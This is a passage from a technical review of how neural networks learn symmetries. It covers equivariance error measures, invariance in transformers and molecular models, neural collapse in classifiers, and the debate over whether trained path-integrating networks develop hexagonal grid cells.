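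The weights here have the same circulant pattern as the co-occurrences of months, except that the small filters connecting the neurons also have to rotate. Convolution makes the network treat all positions alike, but it does not link detectors for different angles, so training must have produced this pattern.

The finding covers a few families that researchers picked out by eye, and it is weak evidence about the network's output. A network can have curve detectors for every angle and still fail to recognise an upside-down dog.

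### Measuring how far a network is from symmetric

The simplest measure applies K random transformations to each of N inputs and averages the discrepancy:

error = (1/NK) · Σᵢ Σⱼ D(ρ(gⱼ)f(xᵢ), f(gⱼxᵢ))

D is a measure of the difference between two outputs, and ρ(gⱼ) is the identity for invariance. For classifiers, *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), which is zero only when the two sets of class probabilities p and q are identical. Suppose a network choosing between two classes is 90% sure that an upright object is a chair and 60% sure after a rotation. The divergence is 0.9·log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, but accuracy would not change because the network answers "chair" both times.

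This error depends on the orientation in which the data happen to be stored. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, avoid that by comparing each output with the average over the whole group. They undo the transformation on every output, then compute the spread:

A² = average of ‖f(gx)‖² − ‖average of ρ(g)⁻¹f(gx)‖²

Suppose a network predicts energies of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for four orientations of a molecule. The mean square is 1.005 and the squared mean is 1, so A is the square root of their difference, 0.005, or about 0.07.

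For continuous transformations we can also ask what an infinitesimal one does. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, use

Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ(g_t)⁻¹f(g_t x)] at t = 0

where g_t is, for example, a rotation by the angle t. Their local equivariance error averages the size of this derivative over the data, scaled by the size of the output. Because the derivative obeys the chain rule, it can be split between layers. If f₁ is the first layer, f₂ the second, and J₂ the matrix of f₂'s derivatives, then

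L(f₂∘f₁)(x) = (Lf₂)(f₁(x)) + J₂·(Lf₁)(x)

The first term is the second layer's own violation of the symmetry, and the second term is the first layer's violation after it has passed through the second layer.

A small derivative does not guarantee symmetry under large transformations. For example, the derivative of f(a, b) = a² + 1.1b² under rotation is 0.2ab, which is zero at (1, 0), yet a quarter-turn from that point changes the output from 1 to 1.1. If every photograph in the data is upright, the Lie derivative tests only slight tilts. It cannot test reflections, because no series of small transformations produces a reflection.

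All of these errors are zero for a network that gives the same invariant answer to every input, so a low value means little unless the network is also accurate. Even in an accurate network, a low value may reflect insensitivity to input changes in general. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) found that reducing the invariance error for one group made networks less sensitive to any change in the input. A useful control is therefore to change the input by the same amount in a way that no transformation in the group would.

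### Symmetry in random networks

Some symmetry is present before training. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, analysed networks with one hidden layer and random Gaussian weights. As the width grows, the similarity of two inputs x and y in the hidden layer approaches

k(x, y) = average of φ(w·x + b)·φ(w·y + b) over random w and b

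where φ is the activation function. Now rotate both inputs by R. Since w·(Rx) = (Rᵀw)·x, and a Gaussian distribution makes Rᵀw exactly as likely as w, the average stays the same. The activations themselves change, but the similarities between them do not.

The same argument applies to the way the layer stretches small distances. With φ(z) = z²/√3 and weights and biases of variance 1, a small step at distance r from the origin is lengthened by a factor whose square is

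(4/3)(1 + r²) for a sideways step and (4/3)(1 + 3r²) for an outward step

At r = 1, outward steps grow √2 times as much as sideways ones, whatever the direction of the point from the origin.

A network of finite width has this symmetry only approximately. The similarity is an average over independent neurons, so its typical error shrinks as 1/√n with the number of neurons n. Going from 100 neurons to 10,000 reduces the error tenfold. Because this rate is predicted, the result is closer to the physicist's idea of emergent symmetry than anything in the language models. But it involves no learning and has little to do with vision. For a picture, the "rotations" are all changes to the list of pixel values that preserve lengths and angles, so the similarities also stay about the same when the pixels of every picture are scrambled in the same way.

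Training breaks this symmetry. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues report that classifiers learn to stretch the regions near decision boundaries, where a small change in the input should change the answer. They found this in networks trained on small two-dimensional tasks, in deeper networks trained on images, and in a network trained without labels. A very wide network whose hidden layer barely changes during training would keep the symmetry.

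### What small transformers learn from transformed copies

The usual way to teach a network a symmetry is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples with the same labels. Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested how many copies a transformer needs. Their networks had two layers with one attention head each and about 51,000 parameters. Each input was a point cloud, a set of points sampled from the surface of an object, and the networks received no information about their order.

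The experiments used two main datasets. In the first, networks had to identify ten kinds of object from their shape. The second has five classes that differ in topology: a sphere, a torus, a double torus, two separate spheres, and two linked tori. None of the transformations tested, including severe stretching, changes an object's topology, so every label in the second dataset remains correct. This dataset was meant to rule out the possibility that a network fails because the transformation has made the original label wrong.

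| Transformations | Continuous degrees of freedom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 1 | Few copies needed |
| Shifts | 3 | Few copies needed |
| Rotations | 3 | Learned well, but needed more copies for everyday objects |
| Rotations and shifts | 6 | Learned well for topology, harder for objects |
| Rotations, shifts and scaling | 7 | Learned well for topology, harder for objects |
| Linear maps that preserve volume | 8 | Lower accuracy and higher error even with many copies |
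| All invertible linear maps | 9 | As above |
| All invertible linear maps and shifts | 12 | As above |

Santos-Escriche and colleagues conclude that transformers have an affinity for transformations that preserve angles (the first five rows of the table). Thin coverage may be a simpler explanation, because the order of the rows also follows the number of degrees of freedom, and a fixed number of random copies covers a larger group more thinly. They themselves give thin coverage as one reason why combined rotations and shifts are harder than either alone. The topology results are some evidence against it being the full explanation, since seven degrees of freedom caused little trouble there and eight caused a lot. A cleaner test would compare groups of equal dimension, only one of which preserves angles.

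A function that is exactly invariant to shifts and to rotations is also invariant to a rotation followed by a shift. Trained networks are only approximately invariant, so the two errors can add up when the symmetries are combined. The network also has to achieve both invariances with the same attention head. Adding heads brought only small improvements, and there was no sign that different heads handled different symmetries.

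### Beyond the training range

Santos-Escriche and colleagues checked whether the networks had learned the symmetry or only the examples by training them on small transformations and testing them on larger ones. They trained the networks on rotations below 90 degrees, shifts below 1.5 units and enlargements below 1.5 times, then tested them on rotations of 90 to 180 degrees, shifts of 1.5 to 3 units and enlargements of 1.5 to 2 times.

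A network that learns invariance to turns of 80 degrees won't necessarily be invariant to turns of 160 degrees. If g is a turn of 80 degrees and f(gx) = f(x) for every input x, then f(g²x) = f(gx) = f(x). But training establishes f(gx) = f(x) only for objects near their usual orientation. The step f(g²x) = f(gx) needs the same invariance for an object that has already turned by 80 degrees, and nothing in the training data requires that.

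The transformers nevertheless stayed largely invariant. For rotations and reflections, they came close to PointNet, an architecture with special modules that can learn to bring an object into a standard orientation. DeepSets, a simpler design that processes each point separately and adds up the results, did much worse. All three handled enlargement well. Shifts were the hardest, although the transformers had easily learned invariance to shifts within the training range. For large shifts, the transformers still had smaller invariance errors than PointNet, while DeepSets did little better than guessing. In further experiments, performance on large shifts varied with the training settings, with no clear pattern.

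### Attention scores that ignore orientation

A transformer can become invariant to rotation through its attention scores. Ignoring normalisation, the score between points xᵢ and xⱼ is

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀBxⱼ / √d

where the matrix B combines the query and key weights and d is the size of the vectors. Turning the whole object by R replaces each x with Rx, so the score becomes

xᵢᵀ(RᵀBR)xⱼ / √d

If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, B = αI, then RᵀBR = αRᵀR = αI, so rotating both points doesn't change their score. The score is then proportional to the dot product of the two points, which depends only on their distances from the origin and the angle between them. With any other B, some rotation changes some score. For example, if B is diagonal with entries 1, 1 and 2, the product xᵀBx is 1 for the point (1, 0, 0) and 2 after a rotation moves that point to (0, 0, 1).

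Attention depends only on the differences between scores in the same row, because adding a constant to all of them cancels out when the network converts them to weights. The exact condition for stable attention is therefore weaker:

xᵢᵀ(RᵀBR − B)(xⱼ − xₖ) = 0 for all points i, j and k

For three-dimensional coordinates, this leaves no extra freedom unless the whole cloud lies in a plane. Otherwise the points and the differences between them both span all three dimensions, so RᵀBR must equal B. But the real networks first turn each point's coordinates into 64 numbers, so B has to satisfy this condition only on the part of the 64-dimensional space that the clouds occupy.

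When Santos-Escriche and colleagues rotated new objects, the attention weights hardly changed in networks trained on rotated objects. This fits the explanation but does not establish it, because a head that attended to every point equally would also have perfectly stable weights, whatever B was. The researchers leave interventions on these mechanisms to future work.

The mechanism for shifts is easier to recognise. In the first layer, every point attended mostly to the same point, and the attention output pointed in the opposite direction to the residual stream. Together these amount to subtracting a landmark. If the attention weights aᵢⱼ for each point i add up to 1 and do not change, then a shift t disappears:

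(xᵢ + t) − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(xⱼ + t) = xᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

The subtraction needs the residual connection, which carries xᵢ past the attention head. Comparing attention-only networks with and without residual connections tests this explanation, and only those with them learned to be both accurate and invariant to shifts.

For tasks whose answer should rotate with the input, such as predicting which way a surface faces, the attention weights were again nearly invariant. Exact equivariance for every possible input would require the matrix that produces the values to be a multiple of the identity, and it was not close to one. But the dot products between value vectors hardly changed under rotation, so the layer may be approximately equivariant on real objects but not on all inputs.

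### When a small head has to break the symmetry

In three dimensions, the rotation mechanism needs queries and keys with at least three numbers each, because αI has rank 3 when α is nonzero. With only two numbers each, a head can compute x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, which ignores the third axis, or a rotated version of this score. A head of that size is rotation-invariant only if it gives every pair the same score.

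Chlon and Chlon (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, calculate exactly how much worse a head with limited capacity does when it must be symmetric. Suppose a head compares directions in space, and the ideal score depends only on the angle between them. This score splits into spherical harmonics, which come in blocks of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. A symmetric head has to use a block whole or leave it out, because rotations mix the members of a block, while an unrestricted head with k dimensions can use the k strongest members even if that splits a block.

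Let U be the total squared strength of the k strongest members, and I the largest total that whole blocks of combined size at most k can reach. If the noise in the training targets has variance σ², symmetry raises the lowest achievable log loss by

(U − I) / 2σ²

In the paper's example, the strengths are 1 for the first block, 0.8 for the second and 0.6 for the third. With k = 6, the best unrestricted head takes the first two blocks and two members of the third, so U = 1 + 3·0.64 + 2·0.36 = 3.64. The best symmetric head takes the first two blocks and leaves two dimensions unused, so I = 2.92. Since U is larger, every optimal head breaks the symmetry. Rotating an optimal head gives another optimal head, so the set of optimal heads as a whole is still symmetric.

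Chlon and Chlon trained heads of 1 to 20 dimensions to reproduce the scores directly, with three seeds each. As predicted, the heads were almost perfectly symmetric at 1, 4, 9 and 16 dimensions, where whole blocks fit, and clearly asymmetric at all other sizes. The theory applies less neatly to real heads, which turn scores into attention weights. When attention is nearly even, the theory predicts symmetry at 3, 8 and 15 dimensions instead, and the results agreed at the sizes tested. When attention concentrated on fewer points, asymmetric heads beat every symmetric head made of whole blocks at 16 of the 20 sizes. At 10 dimensions, training settled on an asymmetric head although a better symmetric one existed, so limited capacity does not explain the asymmetry there.

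An asymmetric network therefore does not prove that the data were lopsided or that training stopped too early. Heads in large models often have 64 or 128 dimensions, which is ample for directions in three-dimensional space. But blocks grow fast in higher dimensions. For directions in 16 dimensions, the first three blocks have 1, 16 and 135 members, so a symmetric head with 64 dimensions could not use the third.

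In *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, Duan and Montúfar (2025) studied networks without activation functions in which the rank of the whole map from input to output is limited. They found that with squared error, built-in symmetry and data augmentation lead to the same best solutions. They warn that this is generally false for more complicated networks or other losses.

### Physics models that learn rotation from data

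A molecule's energy does not depend on its orientation, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Many models of molecules have these rules built in. Domina and colleagues studied PET, a transformer that instead learns them from randomly rotated examples. PET receives the distances and directions between neighbouring atoms, so it has only invariance to shifts built in.

They compared the symmetry error A with the error of the predictions. The median ratio was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress, a measure of the internal forces in a material. These percentages overstate the harm, because the squared error averaged over all orientations has two parts:

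average squared error = (error of the averaged prediction)² + A²

Here the averaged prediction is the mean of the predictions over all orientations, after each is rotated back to the original orientation. Removing the symmetry error entirely would therefore reduce the squared error by roughly 1% for energy, 10% for forces and 7% for stress. These figures are only a rough guide because the ratios are medians over individual structures.

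Domina and colleagues also measured how features in each part of the network vary as the molecule turns. They split each feature's average square into contributions from the irreps of the group of rotations and reflections. In a plane, for example, a feature that varies with the angle θ as 3 + 2cos θ has an average square of 9 + 2 = 11, of which 82% is invariant and 18% varies like one component of an arrow. In three dimensions, each irrep has a degree λ, which is 0 for quantities that stay the same under rotation, 1 for arrows, and higher for more intricate patterns. A second label gives the behaviour under reflection.

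The untrained network already tended to produce invariant outputs, with almost no components above degree 2. For about the first 20 epochs, its predictions stayed mostly invariant, even for forces, which should rotate with the molecule. The vector part of the force predictions then became dominant quite abruptly. The degree-2 part of the stress appeared only around epoch 200. Some of the symmetry errors for stress rose during training because the initial predictions were close to zero, and a prediction of zero is perfectly symmetric.

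PET had difficulty learning targets that the initial network could barely express. One such target, built from the products a·(b × c) of the bonds in a small molecule, does not change under rotation but changes sign under reflection. PET made no progress on it for about 120 epochs. Then the features that change sign under reflection became active, and both the prediction error and the symmetry error fell steeply. The delay is probably because the network has to combine three directions to form such a quantity, and gradients provide little guidance until it has begun to do so.

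The network did worse on a degree-8 component of the electron density. Its prediction error did not improve over 2,000 epochs, and it learned to predict zero. Its symmetry error fell anyway, which shows that this measure is misleading by itself. The same network learned the target when Domina and colleagues supplied directional information up to degree 4 or 8 at the input, but information up to degree 2 was not enough.

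They saw a similar pattern in a network that classifies particle tracks in a detector. It usually gave the same answer in every orientation, and the exceptions were mostly small structures that it classified unreliably anyway. In both domains, the networks seem to learn symmetry approximately, failing mostly on inputs where they also make other errors.

### Symmetric outputs from asymmetric parts

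PET's last hidden layer contains many kinds of variation that the energy does not need, and the final linear step has to filter them out. A nearly invariant output can therefore come from features that are far from invariant, though those features may still be equivariant. A symmetric output can also come from parts that are not symmetric, as in the three-neuron network with c = 0, and such a symmetry can be fragile.

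Suppose that a network adds up two internal functions of x:

p₁(x) = x² + x and p₂(x) = x⁴ − x

The output x² + x⁴ is the same for x and −x, but only because the terms +x and −x in the network's parts happen to cancel. Strengthening p₂, the part that contains −x, by 10% leaves a term −0.1x in the output, which breaks the symmetry. A network with the parts x² and x⁴ computes the same output but stays symmetric however we change the strength of either part.

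*Low-Rank Networks Recover Weight and Functional Symmetry Better* reports that training can produce networks with either symmetric or asymmetric internal functions. The networks have a narrow bottleneck and learn from one example at a time, without mirrored copies. In successful runs, they recovered a function that was symmetric everywhere, and their internal functions were symmetric too. Their first-layer neurons formed mirror pairs with matching outgoing weights, such as φ(wx + b) and φ(−wx + b), which swap places when x changes sign. Other networks had low loss and nearly symmetric outputs but asymmetric internal functions, so measuring the output could not have distinguished the two kinds.

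There is a theoretical reason to expect a bottleneck to help. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) points out that a symmetric function can first reduce its input to the quantities that the symmetry leaves unchanged. For example, the function

C(v) = ‖v‖⁴ − 2(w·v)² + 1

depends only on the length of v and its component along w, even if v has a thousand entries. Any rotation that keeps w fixed leaves both numbers the same. A network that prefers to pass as few numbers as possible through its middle layers is therefore drawn towards symmetric solutions. It can also go too far, and adopt a symmetry that the task does not have.

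Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make a much broader argument in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They took small networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing among random variations. Each network draws one picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. They then trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures, including a roughly symmetric skull.

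The two networks produced almost identical outputs but differed internally. In the bred network, the hidden neurons showed recognisable and often symmetric parts of the picture, and changing a single weight could alter a feature of the skull while keeping it recognisable as a skull. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture irregularly. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation" because it splits up what belongs together and mixes what should be separate. They suggest that large models may have the same defect, and that it could limit their ability to generalise and learn new things.

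The experiment shows clearly that very different internal structures can produce the same picture. It is weaker evidence about gradient descent in general, because the trained networks only had to reproduce the pixels of one picture, and using shared structure for both halves of the skull helped little with that. Networks that learn modular addition also begin with an unstructured solution, and they find the regular one when weight decay penalises memorisation. Large models learn many tasks at once, which makes reusing parts more useful, although nobody has shown that this is enough to produce shared structure.

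The comparison, which changes one weight at a time, also favours the bred networks because of how they were selected. Picbreeder produced each new picture by making small random changes to a network, and people kept the results they liked. A network whose picture was ruined by every small change would have had few attractive descendants, so many generations of selection had already favoured tolerance to similar changes. Nothing in the other networks' training rewarded this tolerance. A fairer comparison would include networks trained by gradient descent while their weights are randomly disturbed.

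### The five checks

The point-cloud and physics experiments give the clearest cases to judge.

| Check | Rotation of point clouds | Enlargement of point clouds | Rotation of molecules (PET's energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Yes, invariance of the class probabilities | Yes, invariance of the class probabilities | Yes, invariance of the predicted energy |
| Not built in | Passes | In part; normalisation removes most of the scale | In part; the untrained output is already mostly invariant |
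| Exceeds a null baseline | Passes against a constant output; general insensitivity remains possible | As for rotation | Passes, since the energies are accurate as well as nearly invariant |
| Recurs across runs | Yes, over five seeds | Yes, over five seeds | Similar behaviour in a particle-physics model, which is not a test of new seeds |
| Used by the network | Stable attention fits the proposed mechanism; no intervention | Small attention-only networks can learn it this way; no intervention in the full network | Invariance of the output is clear, its internal cause less so |

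The second check distinguishes cases that look alike from a model's outputs. A transformer needs to learn little to ignore size, because layer normalisation divides each point's vector by its own spread. Its success with larger objects than it saw in training is therefore unsurprising, but it has no comparable component for rotation.

The evidence is weakest on the fifth check, because a symmetric output does not show that the network uses an internal symmetry. For the point clouds, a direct test would be to replace the attention weights for a rotated object with those for the same object upright. If the proposed mechanism is right, the output should hardly change, while weights from a different object should change it more often.

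The source of the symmetry is clearer here than in the calendar case, because researchers put it into the training data by adding transformed copies. In a further test on small molecules, adding more copies transformed within the limited training range also improved predictions for larger transformations. The data did not specify how the network should behave outside that range or which internal mechanism it should use.

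## Symmetric patterns set by the training target: class averages and grid cells

Regular patterns in a network can come from its target outputs and loss function, as well as from its input data. Two well-known examples are the evenly spread class averages in image classifiers and the hexagonal activity patterns in networks that track their position. In both cases, a short calculation from the training target predicts much of the pattern.

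### Neural collapse

An image classifier usually ends with a linear layer. If h is the activation vector just before that layer, class c gets the score w_c·h + b_c, and the network answers with the class that scores highest. Training often continues long after every training image gets the right answer, because the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase. They gave the name "neural collapse" to four changes that happen together:

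1. The activations of all training images in a class converge to their average, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
3. The weight vectors w_c line up with the class means, apart from an overall scale.
4. The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest mean.

With C classes, the cosine between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1). This is the average cosine between C vectors of length 1 that add up to zero, because the squared length of their sum is zero and also equals C plus the cosines of all C(C − 1) ordered pairs. With two classes, the means point in opposite directions. With three, they lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and with four, they form a tetrahedron. With ten, the cosine is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees.

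Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three types (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, with equal numbers of training images per class. They used most of these runs to choose a learning rate, and reported results from the best run for each of the 21 combinations of network and dataset. Training moved the networks towards all four properties. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) adds that collapse is a matter of degree and begins before the training error reaches zero.

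The angles are weaker evidence than they look, because any centred class means of equal length have an average cosine of exactly −1/(C − 1). Only the spread around that average is informative, and even that can be small by chance. In 512 dimensions, ten random vectors, once centred, typically have cosines within about 0.04 of −0.11, or angles of 94 to 99 degrees. Evidence of collapse therefore requires a smaller spread than this. The first property is more convincing, since random activations would not gather at one point per class.

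### A derivation without any images

A simplified model explains the arrangement. In this model, the activation of each training image can be any vector, subject to a limit on the total squared length of the activations and another on that of the weight vectors. Weight decay has a roughly similar effect in real networks. We leave out the biases b_c to keep the calculation short.

Consider two images of the same class with different activations. The standard classification loss, cross-entropy, is convex in the activation, so moving both to their midpoint cannot raise their combined loss, and it reduces their total squared length. In the best solution, all images of class c therefore share one vector h_c. Their loss is

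log(1 + Σ exp(−(w_c − w_c′)·h_c)), summed over the wrong classes c′

Each term depends on the lead of the right class over one wrong class. For a given average lead, the loss is lowest when all the leads are equal, both within a class and, if the classes are equally large, between classes. That average lead is

m = (1/(C − 1)) · Σ_c (w_c − w̄)·h_c

where w̄ is the average weight vector. With limited lengths, m is largest when w̄ is zero and every h_c is the same positive multiple of w_c, which is the third property.

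Equal leads now mean that w_c·w_c′ has the same value a for every pair of different classes. Because the weight vectors sum to zero, ‖w_c‖² + (C − 1)a = 0. All the vectors therefore have the same length, and the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1).

For any reordering of the classes, of which there are 3,628,800 with ten classes, some rotation or reflection moves each class mean to its new place. With five classes, the means form the same set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions that appeared in networks trained on S₅. Ziyin and colleagues count neural collapse among the structures that they trace to parameter symmetries, but the derivation above does not need that hypothesis.

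The arrangement does not depend on what the images show. The model predicts the same arrangement even with random labels, provided that the network can memorise them. Equal angles between "cat", "dog" and "lorry" therefore do not show that the network has learned anything about cats, dogs or lorries. If anything, they show that the last layer has discarded the resemblance between cats and dogs.

### Unequal classes and too many classes

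The derivation assumed that every class has the same number of images. Suppose instead that two classes have no training images. Exchanging their weight vectors leaves the loss unchanged. Since the loss is convex in the weights, replacing both vectors with their average cannot raise it, and this makes them shorter overall. The best solution therefore gives both classes the same vector. If each class has a handful of images, the two vectors differ but remain close together. The simplified model thus predicts that the weight vectors of rare classes cluster instead of spreading out evenly. Retraining on unequal classes would test whether balanced labels produce the symmetry.

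The arrangement also needs at least C − 1 dimensions, so four classes in a plane cannot all be equally far apart. If they form a square, each class has two neighbours and one opposite, and rotations and reflections of the square produce only 8 of the 24 possible reorderings. Something other than the balanced labels, such as the images or the random seed, must then determine which classes are neighbours.

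Language models are far beyond this limit. Predicting the next token is a classification task with one class per token, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 dimensions. For C vectors in p dimensions, the average squared cosine between two different vectors is at least

(C − p) / (p(C − 1))

For GPT-2, this gives a typical cosine of at least 0.036 in size, whereas full collapse would require −0.00002 for every pair. Random directions also have cosines of about 0.036 in size, so nearly equal angles between token vectors would not be evidence of collapse.

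Language models also fail to meet two other conditions. Some tokens are far more common than others, and the training error cannot reach zero because the same opening words can continue in several ways. We should therefore not expect exact neural collapse in a language model. The angles between its token vectors can then reflect how the words are used in text, as they do for the months.

### Collapse on training images only

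Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy and resistance to adversarial changes (small alterations designed to fool a network) improved as collapse progressed, and they attribute these benefits partly to the geometry. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) disputes how close this connection is. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, the activations of test images did not collapse. In several settings, networks with stronger collapse on the training images did worse on test images or on new tasks.

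Complete collapse on test images is impossible for most networks. If all test images of dogs had the same activation, they would all get the same answer, so accuracy on dogs would be either 0% or 100%. Collapse could also plausibly harm performance on a new task, because activations that are the same for every dog cannot be used to tell a poodle from a terrier. The improvement that Papyan and colleagues observed may come from longer training rather than from the symmetry.

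### Grid cells and the claims about trained networks

The second example comes from neuroscience. A grid cell is a neuron in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, that fires when an animal is at any of many spots in its surroundings. The spots form a triangular lattice in which each has six nearest neighbours, so researchers call the pattern hexagonal. Grid cells are grouped into modules. The lattices of cells in the same module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. A rodent has a handful of modules with different spacings. Place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus, fire at one or a few places without a regular pattern.

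Many researchers believe that grid cells help with path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Several groups therefore trained recurrent networks, which update their activations step by step, to track position from a sequence of velocities. Cueva and Wei reported grid-like units in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), although many of their lattices were square. In the same year, Banino and colleagues wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". In 2019, Sorscher and colleagues proposed a theory of when hexagonal lattices should form, and they developed it further in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023). One of that paper's main claims is that recurrent networks trained to path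 integrate develop hexagonal grid cells if their activations cannot be negative.

The usual measure of how hexagonal a unit's activity pattern is is called the grid score. Researchers map the unit's average activity across the room, compute how well the map matches shifted copies of itself, and correlate the resulting picture with rotated copies of that picture. A hexagonal lattice looks the same after turns of 60 and 120 degrees, but not after 30, 90 or 150. One common version of the score is the average correlation at 60 and 120 degrees minus the average at 30, 90 and 150. A similar score based on 90-degree turns detects square lattices.

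### Over 11,000 networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how often such networks form grids. They trained more than 11,000 networks on paths through a simulated 2.2 by 2.2 metre room, varying the architecture, activation function, optimiser and other settings. Most networks learned to estimate their position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed possible grid units.

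The criterion was generous, since a network counted as a success if a single unit scored above 0.8, and some units reached high scores without a repeating pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues also concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before. The share of successes therefore means little by itself, because other settings would have given a different share. Comparing the different encodings of position that the networks had to output is more informative.

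| Encoding of position in the target | Result |
|---|---|
| Two coordinates, or distance and angle | No grids |
| Simulated place cells with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) response | No grids |
| Place cells with a difference of two Gaussians | Grids at most rarely |
| Place cells with a difference of two softmaxes | Grids in many runs, if the width is right |
| The same, but with several fields and widths per simulation | Accurate positions, no grids |

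A difference of Gaussians is a central bump minus a wider one, so the place cell's response is positive in the centre and negative in a surrounding ring. The softmax version scales each bump so that its values add up to 1 over all the place cells before subtracting. Schaeffer and colleagues found that earlier papers described the version without softmax but used the softmax version in their code.

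The target also determined the spacing of the grids, with wider place cells giving wider grids. Almost every network had only one spacing, unlike the brain. Of 1,086 runs with carefully chosen differences of Gaussians, one surpassed the scores typical of the softmax version, but two runs with the same settings and different seeds did not.

### Why the encoding matters

Sorscher and colleagues' theory explains much of this table. A network with limited resources does best by representing the patterns that account for most of the variance in its targets, as PCA would. If the place cells cover the room evenly and have the same shape, these patterns are waves, for the same reason that a circulant matrix has sines and cosines as eigenvectors. The strength of each wave depends on the shape of the place cells.

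Take a central bump of width σ and subtract a fraction a of a bump twice as wide:

p(r) = exp(−r²/2σ²) − a·exp(−r²/8σ²)

where r is the distance from the centre. In a large room, a wave with spatial frequency k (2π divided by its wavelength) has a strength proportional to

[exp(−σ²k²/2) − 4a·exp(−2σ²k²)]²

If a = 0, the place cells are Gaussian and the strength falls steadily from its maximum at k = 0, so the longest waves are the strongest and no particular spacing stands out. If a = 1/4, the positive and negative parts cancel when added over the whole plane, so the strength is zero at k = 0. It then has a single peak at a wavelength of about 6.5σ, which is roughly 80 cm for σ = 12 cm.

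If a = 1, the two bumps have equal heights, and very long waves dominate again, with a strength of 9 at k = 0. A second peak, at a wavelength of 4.6σ, reaches only 0.09. Scaling each bump with a softmax corresponds approximately to a = 1/4, which is why this apparently minor detail of the code had such a large effect.

Waves of the preferred wavelength are equally strong in all directions, so the wavelength alone does not produce a hexagonal pattern. Requiring nonnegative activations narrows the choice of patterns, because a pattern with negative values needs a constant added to it, and the constant carries no information about position.

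| Pattern | Lowest value | Variance | Variance divided by the squared constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wave (stripes) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Two waves at right angles (square lattice) | −2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Three waves 60 degrees apart (hexagonal lattice) | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

The hexagonal lattice varies most for a given constant because the three waves never reach their lowest points together. This simplifies an argument that Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, trace to Dordek and colleagues. Sorscher and colleagues reach the same result by analysing interactions between triplets of waves.

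### The reply and the answer to it

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that the failures confirmed their theory, because grids appeared where the theory predicted them and nowhere else. They reported that hexagonal grids appeared close to 100% of the time when the theory's conditions held. They considered the softmax targets robust to changes in width. They also argued that Gaussian targets could produce lattices with suitable settings, and released code that did so. The two sides also disagreed about how to normalise a difference of Gaussians, which the calculation above shows is an important choice.

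Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered each point with further experiments. The demonstration of robustness covered widths from 11 to 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 8 to 20 cm and found that grids disappeared over much of that range, even when they increased the number of hidden units from 1,024 to 4,096 to match the published settings. The new code for Gaussian targets used a more complicated network that randomly switched off half of the relevant units during training. This network produced square lattices, which vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues switched off fewer units, although the network still tracked its position.

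They also found two results that the theory does not explain well. Networks formed grids only some of the time, even when their targets had a suitable preferred wavelength. Switching from an activation function that allows negative values to ReLU raised the scores for hexagonal lattices, but it raised those for square lattices more. The theory analyses the best static representation of the targets, so it may miss effects of training and of the recurrent connections.

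The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since both accept that the encoding of the target is decisive. Sorscher and colleagues' theory therefore still describes the conditions that favour grids, although those conditions are not sufficient to produce them. Thousands of networks learned path integration without forming grids, which contradicts the broader claim that grids arise generically from path integration with nonnegative activations.

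The favourable conditions may not hold in the brain. The theory needs place cells that cover space evenly as a population and that each have a negative surround. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues examined both assumptions in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) and consider them biologically unlikely. Dorrell and Whittington agree that Gaussian responses fit real place cells better. But in response to reviewers of their article, they argued that a theory which holds only for certain parameters can still be useful, provided that researchers state the range.

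### What path integration adds

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that networks with no velocity input can form grids if they have the right targets, but path integration still affects the pattern. Dorrell and Whittington note that the lattices in such networks have two orientations 30 degrees apart, whereas those in a real module are aligned. Adding path integration to the training aligns the networks' lattices.

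The reason is that path integration requires equivariance. If g(x) is the activation vector at position x, the network must be able to compute the activations after a step Δx from the current ones. In the simplest case, a matrix does this:

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx)g(x) for every x

Here the group consists of shifts in space. As in modular addition, shifting a wave mixes its cosine and sine, so the network has to store both. A lattice of three waves therefore takes six numbers, which are enough for any number of shifted copies. A second lattice at another angle would take six more, so the network stores fewer numbers when all the lattices are aligned.

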